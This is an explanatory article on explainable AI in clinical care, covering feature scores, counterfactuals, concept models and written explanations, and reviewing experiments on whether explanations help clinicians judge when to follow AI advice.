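### Feature scores

For risk scores and other predictions from a patient's record, the usual explanation is a list of the entries that mattered most. Many programs calculate it with Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing winnings fairly among players. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of getting worse from two signs, a fast pulse and low oxygen:

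| Information included | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither sign | 10% |
| Fast pulse only | 20% |
| Low oxygen only | 30% |
| Both signs | 60% |

If the pulse comes first, it adds 10 points and the oxygen then adds 40. If the oxygen comes first, it adds 20 points and the pulse then adds 30. A sign's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders:

- pulse: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points
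- oxygen: (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points

The two values add up to 50 points, which is exactly the gap between the 10% starting point and the 60% prediction.

The values don't show that the two signs are much more worrying together. Separately they add 10 and 20 points, but together they add 50 rather than 30, and the method splits the extra 20 points equally between them. The values also don't predict the effect of treatment. Giving this patient oxygen might not lower the risk by 30 points, or at all, if the low oxygen is only a symptom of whatever is making the patient worse.

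Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since 20 entries have more than a million possible combinations, so software often estimates the values from a sample. A model normally needs a number for every entry, so the software also has to replace the entries left out of a combination. It may use the average for all patients or a value from a randomly chosen one. These choices can change the scores. Another common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. LIME may rank a different entry first.

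### Similar cases, counterfactuals and clinical concepts

Software can also show past patients who resemble the current one. A typical program compares the numbers that a late layer of a neural network computes for each image, then displays the past images with the closest numbers and their confirmed diagnoses. If nine of the ten closest X-rays came from patients with pneumonia, the physician can look at them and judge whether the resemblance is real. But she can't see why their numbers were close, which might be because the same portable scanner took them all. Most classifiers don't use individual past cases to compute a score, so the similar cases may have had little to do with the answer.

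A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank customer who learns that she would have got a loan if she had asked for $2,000 less, and reports that researchers have designed several hundred algorithms to generate such statements. Most of them search for a small change that would reverse the decision. If the model in the table sends an alert at 50%, the patient with both signs would not have triggered one with a normal pulse (30%) or with normal oxygen (20%). Both counterfactuals are true, so a clinician who sees only one gets an incomplete explanation. She might also mistake it for advice. Slowing the pulse with a drug would lower the model's percentage but might harm a patient whose heart is racing because of blood loss.

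Concept-based methods use findings that clinicians already have names for. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, a network first scores findings such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray and then calculates the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A radiologist who sees no bone spur can correct that score and see how the answer changes, but she still can't see how the network arrived at the original score. The score may also contain other information from the image that helps predict severity, so its label can be misleading.

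### Explanations in words

A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose. In some systems the same model writes both the diagnosis and the reasons, while in others a language model turns another program's feature scores into a paragraph. In both cases the explanation is generated text, which can cite real findings and follow sound medical reasoning without describing the computation behind the diagnosis. A language model that receives only feature scores can't describe that computation because it has no other information about it.

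### Faithful, plausible, satisfying and useful

An explanation can be good in one way and bad in another, so it helps to keep four standards apart:

| Standard | Meaning | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It reflects what actually produced the output | Remove what it marks as important and see how much the output changes |
| Plausibility | It looks right to someone who knows the subject | Compare it with the evidence an expert would cite |
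| Satisfaction | People like it | Ask them |
| Usefulness | People decide better with it | Compare their decisions with and without it |

Suppose X-ray software has learned to recognise a marker that one hospital places on images of its sickest patients. A heat map that highlighted the marker would be faithful but implausible, and very useful because it would show that the software was not relying on the lungs. A map that highlighted the lungs would be plausible but unfaithful, and could persuade a physician to follow the software when she shouldn't.

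Some methods fail basic tests of faithfulness. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Some heat-map methods still produced nearly the same pictures, so those pictures could not have depended much on what the classifier had learned. Grad-CAM's maps did change, so it passed this test, but passing does not prove that its maps are faithful.

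Satisfaction is the easiest standard to measure and probably the least useful to a hospital for judging safety. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the science news site Bioengineer.org, describes a study using clinical scenarios in which physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. The proxies also reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactuals. These preferences don't show which explanation would help anyone notice a wrong diagnosis. The usual methods, such as heat maps and Shapley values, also don't supply the mechanistic explanations that both groups valued. They describe how inputs affect a score, whereas a mechanistic explanation would describe how a disease produces the patient's symptoms.

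Clinicians may also want something more practical than an explanation of the model. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians emphasised how to use and act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures.

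### One alert, two explanations

If two methods explain the same prediction differently, at least one of them may be leaving out something important. In 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this problem for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). Participants saw real examples in which an algorithm had correctly predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs would trigger the hospital's early-warning system. For each example, two methods each listed the three main factors behind the prediction.

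For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's three factors did. For another patient, both methods listed that vital sign but ranked it differently. The discrepancies did not worry the participants much, as long as the alerts were accurate.

This attitude is sensible if a nurse only needs to know which patient to visit. But on a ward she doesn't know in advance which alerts are correct, and Rahman and colleagues showed participants only correct ones. The interviews therefore don't show how clinicians would respond to conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

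The match with the alarm also tests plausibility more than faithfulness. The algorithm might make its prediction at six in the morning mainly because of the patient's breathing, and falling blood pressure might then trigger the alarm at noon. A method that listed breathing would be more faithful than one that listed blood pressure, even though it would seem to have missed the cause.

### Are explanations necessary for trust?

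Many writers think that clinicians should not trust an AI that cannot explain its advice. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

- A clinician should depend on an AI's advice only if she has good reason to think it is reliable for the patient in front of her.
- Test results can't give her that reason, because they are averages over other patients.
- An explanation of the AI's answer can.
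- She must be able to justify her decision to the patient, which she can't do without knowing the AI's reasons.

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They describe two camps. One follows the philosopher Alex London, who gives accuracy priority over explanation. The other follows Luciano Floridi, who wanted to add explicability to the four established principles of biomedical ethics.

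#### Can test results be enough?

Those who side with London point out that doctors routinely use treatments they can't explain. Paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants work by mechanisms that are partly or entirely unclear, and doctors prescribe them because trials showed that they help. They argue that good trials showing that an AI helps would justify using it too.

One reply in the papers that Blackman and Veerapen review is that drug results carry over to new hospitals much better than AI results do. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade. This difference between drugs and AI is real, but it seems a better argument for testing an AI in each hospital than for explaining each answer, since an explanation such as a heat map would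 not have fixed the lighting.

Blackman and Veerapen think clinicians can appraise a black box much as they appraise a drug trial, for example by checking whether the training data included patients like theirs. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes earlier research in which pathologists wanted such information, including what data a tool had learned from and how cautious its decisions were. This information still concerns groups of patients, but a well-calibrated probability would give the clinician some guidance on an individual case without any explanation.

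#### Can an explanation mislead?

An explanation helps a clinician judge an answer only if explanations of wrong answers tend to look worse than explanations of right ones. Suppose an AI is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician finds its explanation convincing for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. She is convinced 885 times, and the AI is right in 765 of those cases, or 86%, compared with the 85% she could expect before reading the explanation. When the explanation fails to convince her, the AI is still right 74% of the time.

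If she found only 30% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing, the AI would be right 94% of the time when its explanation convinced her and 45% of the time when it did not, which would give her a good reason to overrule it in the second case. Experiments have to settle which of these scenarios is closer to the truth, because the answer depends on the AI, the method and the clinician. There is reason for concern, since Rahman and colleagues note that methods applied after a model has made its prediction can give convincing justifications for incorrect answers.

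Requiring explanations may also harm patients if it pushes developers towards simpler models that make more mistakes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that black-box models are not necessarily more accurate. Where a simple model does just as well, there is little reason to prefer one that nobody can understand.

#### Can a clinician justify advice she can't explain?

Justification matters most when something goes wrong. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about possible errors with medical AI, and stress that physicians are responsible for patient outcomes and feel responsible. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. If she follows a black-box AI system, she may not know which facts about the patient led to its recommendation.

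Blackman and Veerapen reply that many such arguments assume that a physician who uses an AI relies on nothing else. A physician who has examined the patient and read the laboratory results has her own reasons, and the AI's answer is one more piece of evidence. This works well when she agrees with the AI. When she follows it against her own judgement, she can say only that it has been right more often than she has in similar cases. That can be a good reason, but a patient may find it unsatisfying.

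The argument therefore shows that a clinician needs evidence that an AI is reliable for patients like hers, but an explanation of each answer is only one possible source of that evidence. The Australian clinicians' views support this. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations are critical for establishing initial trust, but matter less once clinicians are familiar with a tool and have learned how useful it is. But clinicians who seldom learn how their cases ended can become very familiar with an AI without learning how often it is wrong.

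### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law gives some patients a right to an explanation, whether or not it would improve their care. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people who are significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Ankolekar regards the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations, but Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes emergency triage, but most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 does not cover it.

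The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, offers another route to an explanation. It gives people safeguards against decisions based "solely on automated processing", including meaningful information about the logic involved. In most hospitals a clinician formally makes the decision, so these safeguards usually don't apply. As Ankolekar notes, human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation. A patient may have less right to one when a doctor accepts every recommendation without looking than when no doctor sees the case.

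Neither law specifies what makes an explanation meaningful in a clinic. A hospital might give patients a list of Shapley values, which few of them could use. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the AI recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. A hospital could provide most of this without explaining how the AI reached its answer.

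### Explanations as a way of checking

Fok and Weld argue instead that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, for example, but anyone can check a drawn route by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall.

An explanation can make some medical advice quicker to check. Suppose a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a CT scan of 300 images. If software reports a small bleed and marks the image that shows it, she can check that image in a few seconds. If the software reports no bleed, there is no single image to mark, and she has to read the whole scan to check the answer. A hospital could find that marks on images help clinicians reject false alarms but not help them catch disease the software missed.

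Risk scores are even harder to check. If a program estimates a patient's risk of cardiac arrest at 12% and lists age, pulse and a blood result as the main factors, the clinician can confirm that the three entries are correct, but not that they imply a 12% risk. Estimating the risk herself would take as long as it would have without the AI.

On this account, faithfulness matters less than it first appears. A box around a real polyp is useful to an endoscopist even if the software found it from an odd pattern in the lighting. A completely faithful explanation may be useless if it takes longer to check than the original decision. Faithfulness still matters to developers and hospitals, who need to know whether an AI will fail when the lighting changes.

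Explanations in words can also make checking easier if they name things a clinician can look for. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared explanation formats in a randomised experiment with radiologists. LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen* reports that step-by-step reasons best helped the radiologists compare the advice with their own knowledge.

An easy check helps only if the clinician makes it. One of the HIV care providers interviewed by Wu and colleagues would open an explanation if the AI's risk rating differed from the provider's own, but probably not if the two matched. This saves time but misses cases where the clinician and the AI have made the same mistake.

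### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

If the purpose is to help clinicians check decisions, an AI might do better to lay out evidence than to defend a recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". The clinician chooses which hypotheses to consider, perhaps with suggestions from the software, and the software shows the evidence for and against each one without recommending an answer.

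For the feverish patient, the software might list the fever, the cough and the shadow as evidence for pneumonia. For heart failure, it might list his medical history and the same shadow as evidence for, and the fever as evidence against. The physician could then see that the fever distinguishes the two diagnoses, and order a test to help decide between them. If the software gave her only "pneumonia, 0.83" and a heat map, she could accept or reject that conclusion but would learn nothing about heart failure.

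Patients may like this arrangement too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, potential patients trusted a physician's decision less when an AI suggested a preliminary diagnosis during the decision than when it supplied only extra analyses or visualisations. Some worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician.

Miller's proposal faces two serious objections. First, software has to calculate which findings count for and against a diagnosis, and if it uses feature scores to do so, it inherits their problems. Second, leaving out the recommendation removes advice that may be better than the clinician's judgement. In the studies described earlier, when the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, they lost far more by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. A list of evidence would have to help them recognise those right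 answers, and it might not. Considering several hypotheses also takes time, so the approach suits a difficult diagnosis better than a queue of routine scans.

### AICare

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a compromise called AICare, which makes a prediction and gives clinicians several ways to examine it. It estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman expecting more than one baby will give birth early. The screen has four parts:

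- a graph of the patient's risk at each visit, with important measurements plotted on top
- a list of every measurement with a score for its importance, which the clinician can click to see its history
- a short summary with advice, written by a language model from DeepSeek
- a comparison with other patients

Sixteen clinicians at three hospital sites in China each assessed ten real, anonymised cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary record that contained no prediction. About half used AICare first. The cases included some that the model had got wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy only at one hospital, and had usable screen recordings for 12 participants:

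| Measure | Participants | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Accuracy, all | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy, senior | 5 | 56% | 80% |
| Accuracy, junior | 3 | 73% | 60% |
| Seconds per case, senior | 9 | 114 | 132 |
| Seconds per case, junior | 3 | 111 | 75 |

In the table, only the changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant. Clinicians became more confident in their assessments, but there is no clear evidence that the assessments improved. At the hospital where accuracy was measured, the AI alone got 80% of the cases right, so there is no sign that clinicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

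The recordings showed that senior clinicians examined the evidence more than juniors did. They inspected points on the risk graph about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification". They think juniors instead used AICare to help organise their analysis, and worry that juniors could come to accept its output without checking it.

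The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is very weak. The fall in junior accuracy amounts to two more wrong answers from three people, who had five cases in each condition. The label "junior" is also doubtful, because Zhu and colleagues define it as five years' experience or less, and only one of the eight participants at the hospital had so little. The group sizes fit the participant list only if the other two "juniors" were nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience. The difference may therefore reflect profession more than expertise.

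The study also can't show whether explanations helped, because participants who saw no explanations also saw no prediction. Including a group that saw only the predicted risk would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of the prediction.

The interviews show more clearly how clinicians used the explanations. One physician, who usually looked at albumin and potassium, found that AICare gave weight to sodium and the hormone PTH, and said this would prompt her to read the literature. A chief physician distrusted the system because she thought the priority it gave to cystatin C, a kidney marker, contradicted medical knowledge. Both compared the explanation with what they already believed, which catches some errors but could also lead them to reject a correct prediction because the reason for it was unfamiliar.

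Another chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned digestive disease although the patient's record had a value of zero for it. She could check this by looking at a single entry. Zhu and colleagues recommend linking each statement in the summary to the data behind it, which would make such errors much quicker to find.

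## Experiments on heat maps, similar cases and feature scores

The AICare study could not isolate the effect of its explanations. To find out whether explanations help clinicians decide when to follow an AI, an experiment has to meet three requirements:

- Some of the advice is wrong. Otherwise a clinician who accepts everything gets a perfect score.
- Clinicians also judge cases with the same advice but no explanation.
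- The researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice.

Researchers often don't report separate results for right and wrong AI advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, and only 13 of them did so.

In the earlier 100-case example, the clinician's total rose from 87 to 88 when she went from accepting 80% of the right advice to accepting all of it, and from resisting 60% of the wrong advice to resisting 30%. If explanations had caused that change, they would appear helpful in a study that measured only accuracy, although she was no better at telling right advice from wrong.

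If the AI were weaker, so that only the AI was right in 10 cases and only the clinician in 20, the same change would lower her score from 85 to 81.

### Marks on images

Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video. The usual explanation in such studies is a heat map or an outline that marks the part of the image that led to the AI's answer.

In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues used written cases of hospitalised patients to test whether heat maps help clinicians when an AI is biased. Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, and some came with image explanations. Jackson and colleagues list the experiment among the studies in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance and explanations made no difference to performance. A heat map could reveal that a biased model's answer depends on something irrelevant, but it helps only if the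 clinician notices that the marked area is the wrong one and concludes that she should ignore the advice.

A 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues was more favourable. In it, 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine saw chest X-rays with and without annotations. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the annotations improved the internal and emergency physicians' accuracy (p = 0.042) but not the radiologists' (p = 0.12). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the annotations did nothing. These two values are not far apart, so they are weak evidence that annotations help non-specialists more than specialists.

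The title of the X-ray paper claims a benefit only from "correct" advice, so the result doesn't show that annotations help anyone catch an error. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* quotes the researchers as wanting further work on how to present explanations "while minimizing blind over-reliance". The experiment also shows that accuracy can improve without much change in trust. The annotations had little or no effect on how much the physicians trusted the advice, and no meaningful effect on their confidence, but the non-specialists became more accurate.

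In an experiment on brain MRI, most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction rather than the heat map. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, gives their accuracy as 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The final gain of 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Since the heat map came last, even a real gain of that size might have come from reading the scan again.

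*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* comes closer to meeting all three requirements. Participants tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, then saw each photograph again with an AI's prediction. For some participants, the software also highlighted the areas of the face behind the prediction. The researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones:

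| Average change in participants' confidence | Prediction only | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| When the AI was wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

As one would hope, confidence rose more with highlights than without them when the AI was right, and fell more when it was wrong. But the standard errors were large, so these differences between the groups may be noise. The diagnoses did not clearly show the same pattern either. With or without highlights, right predictions helped participants correct their mistakes, while wrong ones either had no significant effect or misled them.

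### Two experiments on melanoma

Dermatologists distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles by features with established names. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built an AI that names such features and shows where they are on the image. Its explanations closely matched those dermatologists gave. Compared with a conventional AI, it significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

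Diagnostic accuracy was slightly higher with explanations than with plain AI advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. In this experiment, explanations raised trust, but there was no clear evidence that the extra trust led to better diagnoses.

A later experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. The researchers recruited 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements, using a webcam for 51 and a dedicated device for 25. Each dermatologist diagnosed eight melanomas and eight moles with the AI's diagnosis in view. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same 16 images with the AI's diagnosis and an explanation. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same.

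| | Dermatologists | Accuracy with plain AI | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| All | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The overall gain of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.013), as was the gain in the webcam group, but the gain in the smaller device group was not. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse, and 22 got the same score.

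The main weakness is that explanations always came second, so dermatologists might have improved through practice or by paying more attention the second time. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which physicians had limited ability to recognise medical images they had seen before, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered these images. But that research used radiology images, and the dermatologists could have forgotten the images and still got better at the task. Giving half of them the explanations first would have dealt with this problem.

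#### Right and wrong advice in the device group

The paper does not report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, but its figures allow a rough estimate for the device group, who made 400 diagnoses in each phase. Without explanations, they agreed with the AI 342 times and were right 336 times. With explanations, they agreed 355 times and were right about 345 times.

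There were only two possible diagnoses, so a dermatologist who disagreed with a wrong AI was right. Let *x* be the net number of extra right diagnoses they accepted from the AI, and *y* the net number of extra wrong ones. If the AI gave the same diagnoses in both phases, then

*x* + *y* = 13 (extra agreements)

*x* − *y* = 9 (extra right answers)

This gives *x* = 11 and *y* = 2. With explanations, the dermatologists accepted 11 more right diagnoses and 2 more wrong ones.

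The AI was right for 86.5% of images in the test set from which the researchers drew these cases. If it was as accurate here, about 54 of its 400 diagnoses were wrong. The dermatologists would then have accepted about 90% of the right diagnoses and 56% of the wrong ones without explanations, and about 93% and 59% with them. Acceptance rose by about three percentage points for both, so the dermatologists were no better at telling which diagnoses to accept. They got more cases right with explanations because they accepted more of the AI's diagnoses, most of which were right.

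These numbers are small and come from the group whose improvement could have been due to chance, so explanations may not have had the same effect on all 76 dermatologists. However, they show that a gain of this size can occur without any improvement in spotting errors.

#### Where the dermatologists looked

The eye-tracking data show more effort when the dermatologist and the AI disagreed. With plain advice, dermatologists made an average of 14.2 fixations (brief pauses of the eyes on one spot) when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7, though the increase may simply reflect the extra material on the screen. When the AI was wrong, there was no significant difference between the phases.

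Eye-tracking cannot show why someone looked at something. A dermatologist who disagrees with the AI may look longer because she is searching for its mistake, or because the lesion is difficult, which would also make her disagree more often. The images also came without the patient's history, and half showed melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are benign.

### Annotated scans of bleeding in the brain

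Another experiment compared all three conditions (no AI, plain advice and explained advice) on scans that might show bleeding inside the skull. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues released the first results in a 2024 preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that *The Lancet Digital Health* later published the trial.

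The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians, including medical trainees, from ten countries. Each reviewed 50 patients' head CT scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Unlike the melanoma study, this study randomised the order. The AI was right in 80% of the cases.

Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice, and that participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotations reduced this under-reliance. They also improved accuracy and confidence, particularly on the harder scans that showed bleeding. This fits the earlier point that marks on a scan make it easier to confirm a bleed than to rule one out.

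Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28) for accuracy with correct, annotated advice compared with no AI. At that ratio, a clinician who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. The ratio combines the benefit of the prediction with the benefit of the annotations, so it does not estimate what the explanations add on their own.

This result also applies to cases where the advice was correct, so clinicians who became more willing to accept every annotated prediction would have improved on them too. Gaube and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion, calling for measures against under-reliance that go beyond current explanations.

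The finding that under-reliance was more harmful depends partly on the mix of cases. The AI was right for 40 of 50 patients and wrong for the other 10. Suppose a clinician rejects 15% of the correct advice and accepts 40% of the wrong advice. She makes six errors by rejecting correct advice and four by accepting wrong advice, even though she errs at a much higher rate when the advice is wrong. The totals matter to a hospital with an AI of that accuracy, but they don't show that clinicians are generally too sceptical.

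*Calibrating Reliance* reports the same imbalance in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals. AI advice raised their accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points, and rejecting correct advice was more common and more harmful than accepting wrong advice. These results are probably not independent of the seven studies Campagner and colleagues compared, since the tasks largely overlap, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy.

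With correct annotated advice, participants read a scan an average of 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment took place in 2023, away from any emergency department, so it did not test current AI or clinicians working under pressure.

### Similar cases and feature scores

Clinicians may find similar cases easy to understand without getting better at detecting wrong advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a 2023 study of chemotherapy prescriptions in which Naiseh and colleagues found this. The 41 physicians and pharmacists in the study used four kinds of explanation: reasons for the individual recommendation (the category that includes feature scores), the model's general logic, similar cases, and counterfactuals. They found similar cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other two.

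Participants were more likely to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. If the same happened in a hospital, the benefit of explanations would depend entirely on how often the AI was right.

An earlier study by the same team suggests why. In interviews, 16 physicians and pharmacists worked with explanations of cancer treatment recommendations. Some skipped the explanations because they found them uninteresting, redundant, too complicated or too slow. Others misunderstood them, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Clinicians who skip an explanation cannot use it to catch an error, and those looking for confirmation may overlook signs that the AI is wrong.

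The team then designed possible remedies with eight participants. In some designs, clinicians would confirm a decision before it took effect, see an alternative to their usual practice, or receive training. These might reduce skipping, but they would also add work. Several participants in the 2023 study were already reluctant to use the software because of the effort its explanations required.

There is less evidence for feature scores than their popularity suggests. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues used Shapley values to explain predictions of antibiotic-resistant infections in intensive care, and concluded that the explanations increased clinicians' trust. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the paper doesn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how their trust was measured. Without that information, the finding is very weak evidence that feature scores increase trust.

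Similar cases may also suit some clinicians better than others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted a method based on prototypes, or typical examples, to help clinicians estimate from images how far a pregnancy has progressed. They studied trust, reliance and performance separately, and emphasised how much clinicians varied in all three. An average across clinicians can hide that an explanation helps some and harms others. In the melanoma experiment, for example, more than a quarter of the dermatologists did worse with explanations.

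#### Drug doses without a right answer

Treatment decisions are harder to test than diagnoses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, by Nagendran and colleagues, studied how the AI Clinician's recommendations influence intensive-care doctors. The doses it recommends have no reference standard, so an experiment on ordinary cases can measure how far a doctor's prescription moves towards the AI's, but not whether the change was right. Two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used a measure of this kind, called weight on advice. If a doctor would have given 10 units, the AI recommends 20, and she then prescribes 15, the advice has a weight of 50%.

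Neither a high weight on advice nor a high rate of agreement is evidence of a good decision. The later simulation with a mannequin avoided this problem by including recommendations that were dangerous by almost any standard. Doctors stopped most of these, but they looked at the AI's explanations no more than they did for safe recommendations, so they must have recognised the danger largely from what they already knew about the patient and the drugs.

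### Higher trust and better choices

Explanations often raise clinicians' trust, but not always. Rosenbacke and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2023 and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, showed no clear change in three, and could rise or fall in the other two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and none examined how much trust was appropriate.

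The studies also measured different things. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. This association between two opinions does not show that adding an explanation would change anyone's trust. In a study of pathologists, about 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Another study used radiologists' confidence in their readings of knee scans as a stand-in for trust, and found no association between confidence and accuracy.

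Jackson and colleagues' review is more recent and also covers performance. Nineteen of its 45 studies examined explanations, 13 of them for their effect on performance and ten for their effect on attitudes such as trust:

| Effect of explanations | Increased | No effect | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with the AI | 5 studies | 6 studies | 2 studies |
| Trust and related attitudes | 4 studies | 3 studies | 3 studies |

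Counting studies in this way ignores their size and quality, and a study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. But the table provides little evidence that explanations reliably improve either outcome.

In two of the studies, explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI. This is a good result if the explanations exposed the mistakes, but it could look like a failure in a study that reported only average trust.

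Overall performance can be misleading too, because a hospital that looks only at this measure might not realise that explanations have made its clinicians easier to mislead. In three studies, wrong advice persuaded clinicians more often when it came with an explanation, and so was more likely to lower their performance. Two of these are among the five studies in which explanations improved performance overall. Clinicians in those two studies gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice, as in the 100-case example.

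Jackson and colleagues found that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' attitudes to AI before the experiment predicted how readily they accepted the AI's recommendations, but none of the studies tested whether those attitudes predicted performance. Wrong advice lowered performance in 9 of the 10 studies that examined its effect. These results suggest that raising clinicians' trust in AI in general will lead them to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice, and that some of the wrong advice will harm patients.

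### Why the experiments disagree

#### The type of explanation

The melanoma explanations named features that dermatologists already use, whereas the neurosurgeons saw a heat map that only marked regions. This may be why accuracy rose in one experiment and not clearly in the other, but the tasks, AI systems and designs also differed. Fewer experiments compare explanations directly. Jackson and colleagues found two that compared explanations of an individual case with explanations of the model as a whole. The case-specific explanations raised performance in one study and agreement with the AI in the other, but only the rise in performance is clearly good. Two other studies compared different case-specific explanations and found no difference in performance.

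The number of explanations shown may also matter. The 2024 melanoma study displayed every explanation the AI produced, including low-confidence ones, while the 2025 study displayed only the most confident one. Chanda and colleagues think this could partly explain why accuracy rose significantly only in the later study. The dermatologists in the 2024 study also had to rate their confidence and trust for each image, which may have distracted them.

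#### Expertise

An explanation can point out something a beginner would have missed, but she may not know enough to tell whether the explanation is wrong. An expert can judge it better but has less to gain when it is right. The results are broadly consistent with this. On chest X-rays, annotations clearly helped only the non-specialists, and the less specialised clinicians found the annotated brain scans especially useful. In a study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but non-experts did not.

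The evidence is not entirely consistent. In the 2024 melanoma study, dermatologists who were more involved in dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained more from explanations, but the 2025 study found no relationship between gains and years of experience. Experts can also misjudge which explanations help them. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a neurology study by Gombolay and colleagues, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. This is a good reason not to choose an explanation based on which one senior staff say they like.

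#### The AI's accuracy

An explanation that mainly makes clinicians more willing to accept advice will help when the AI is right in most disagreements and do harm when it is wrong in most. Two experiments could therefore find opposite effects even if clinicians reacted the same way in both.

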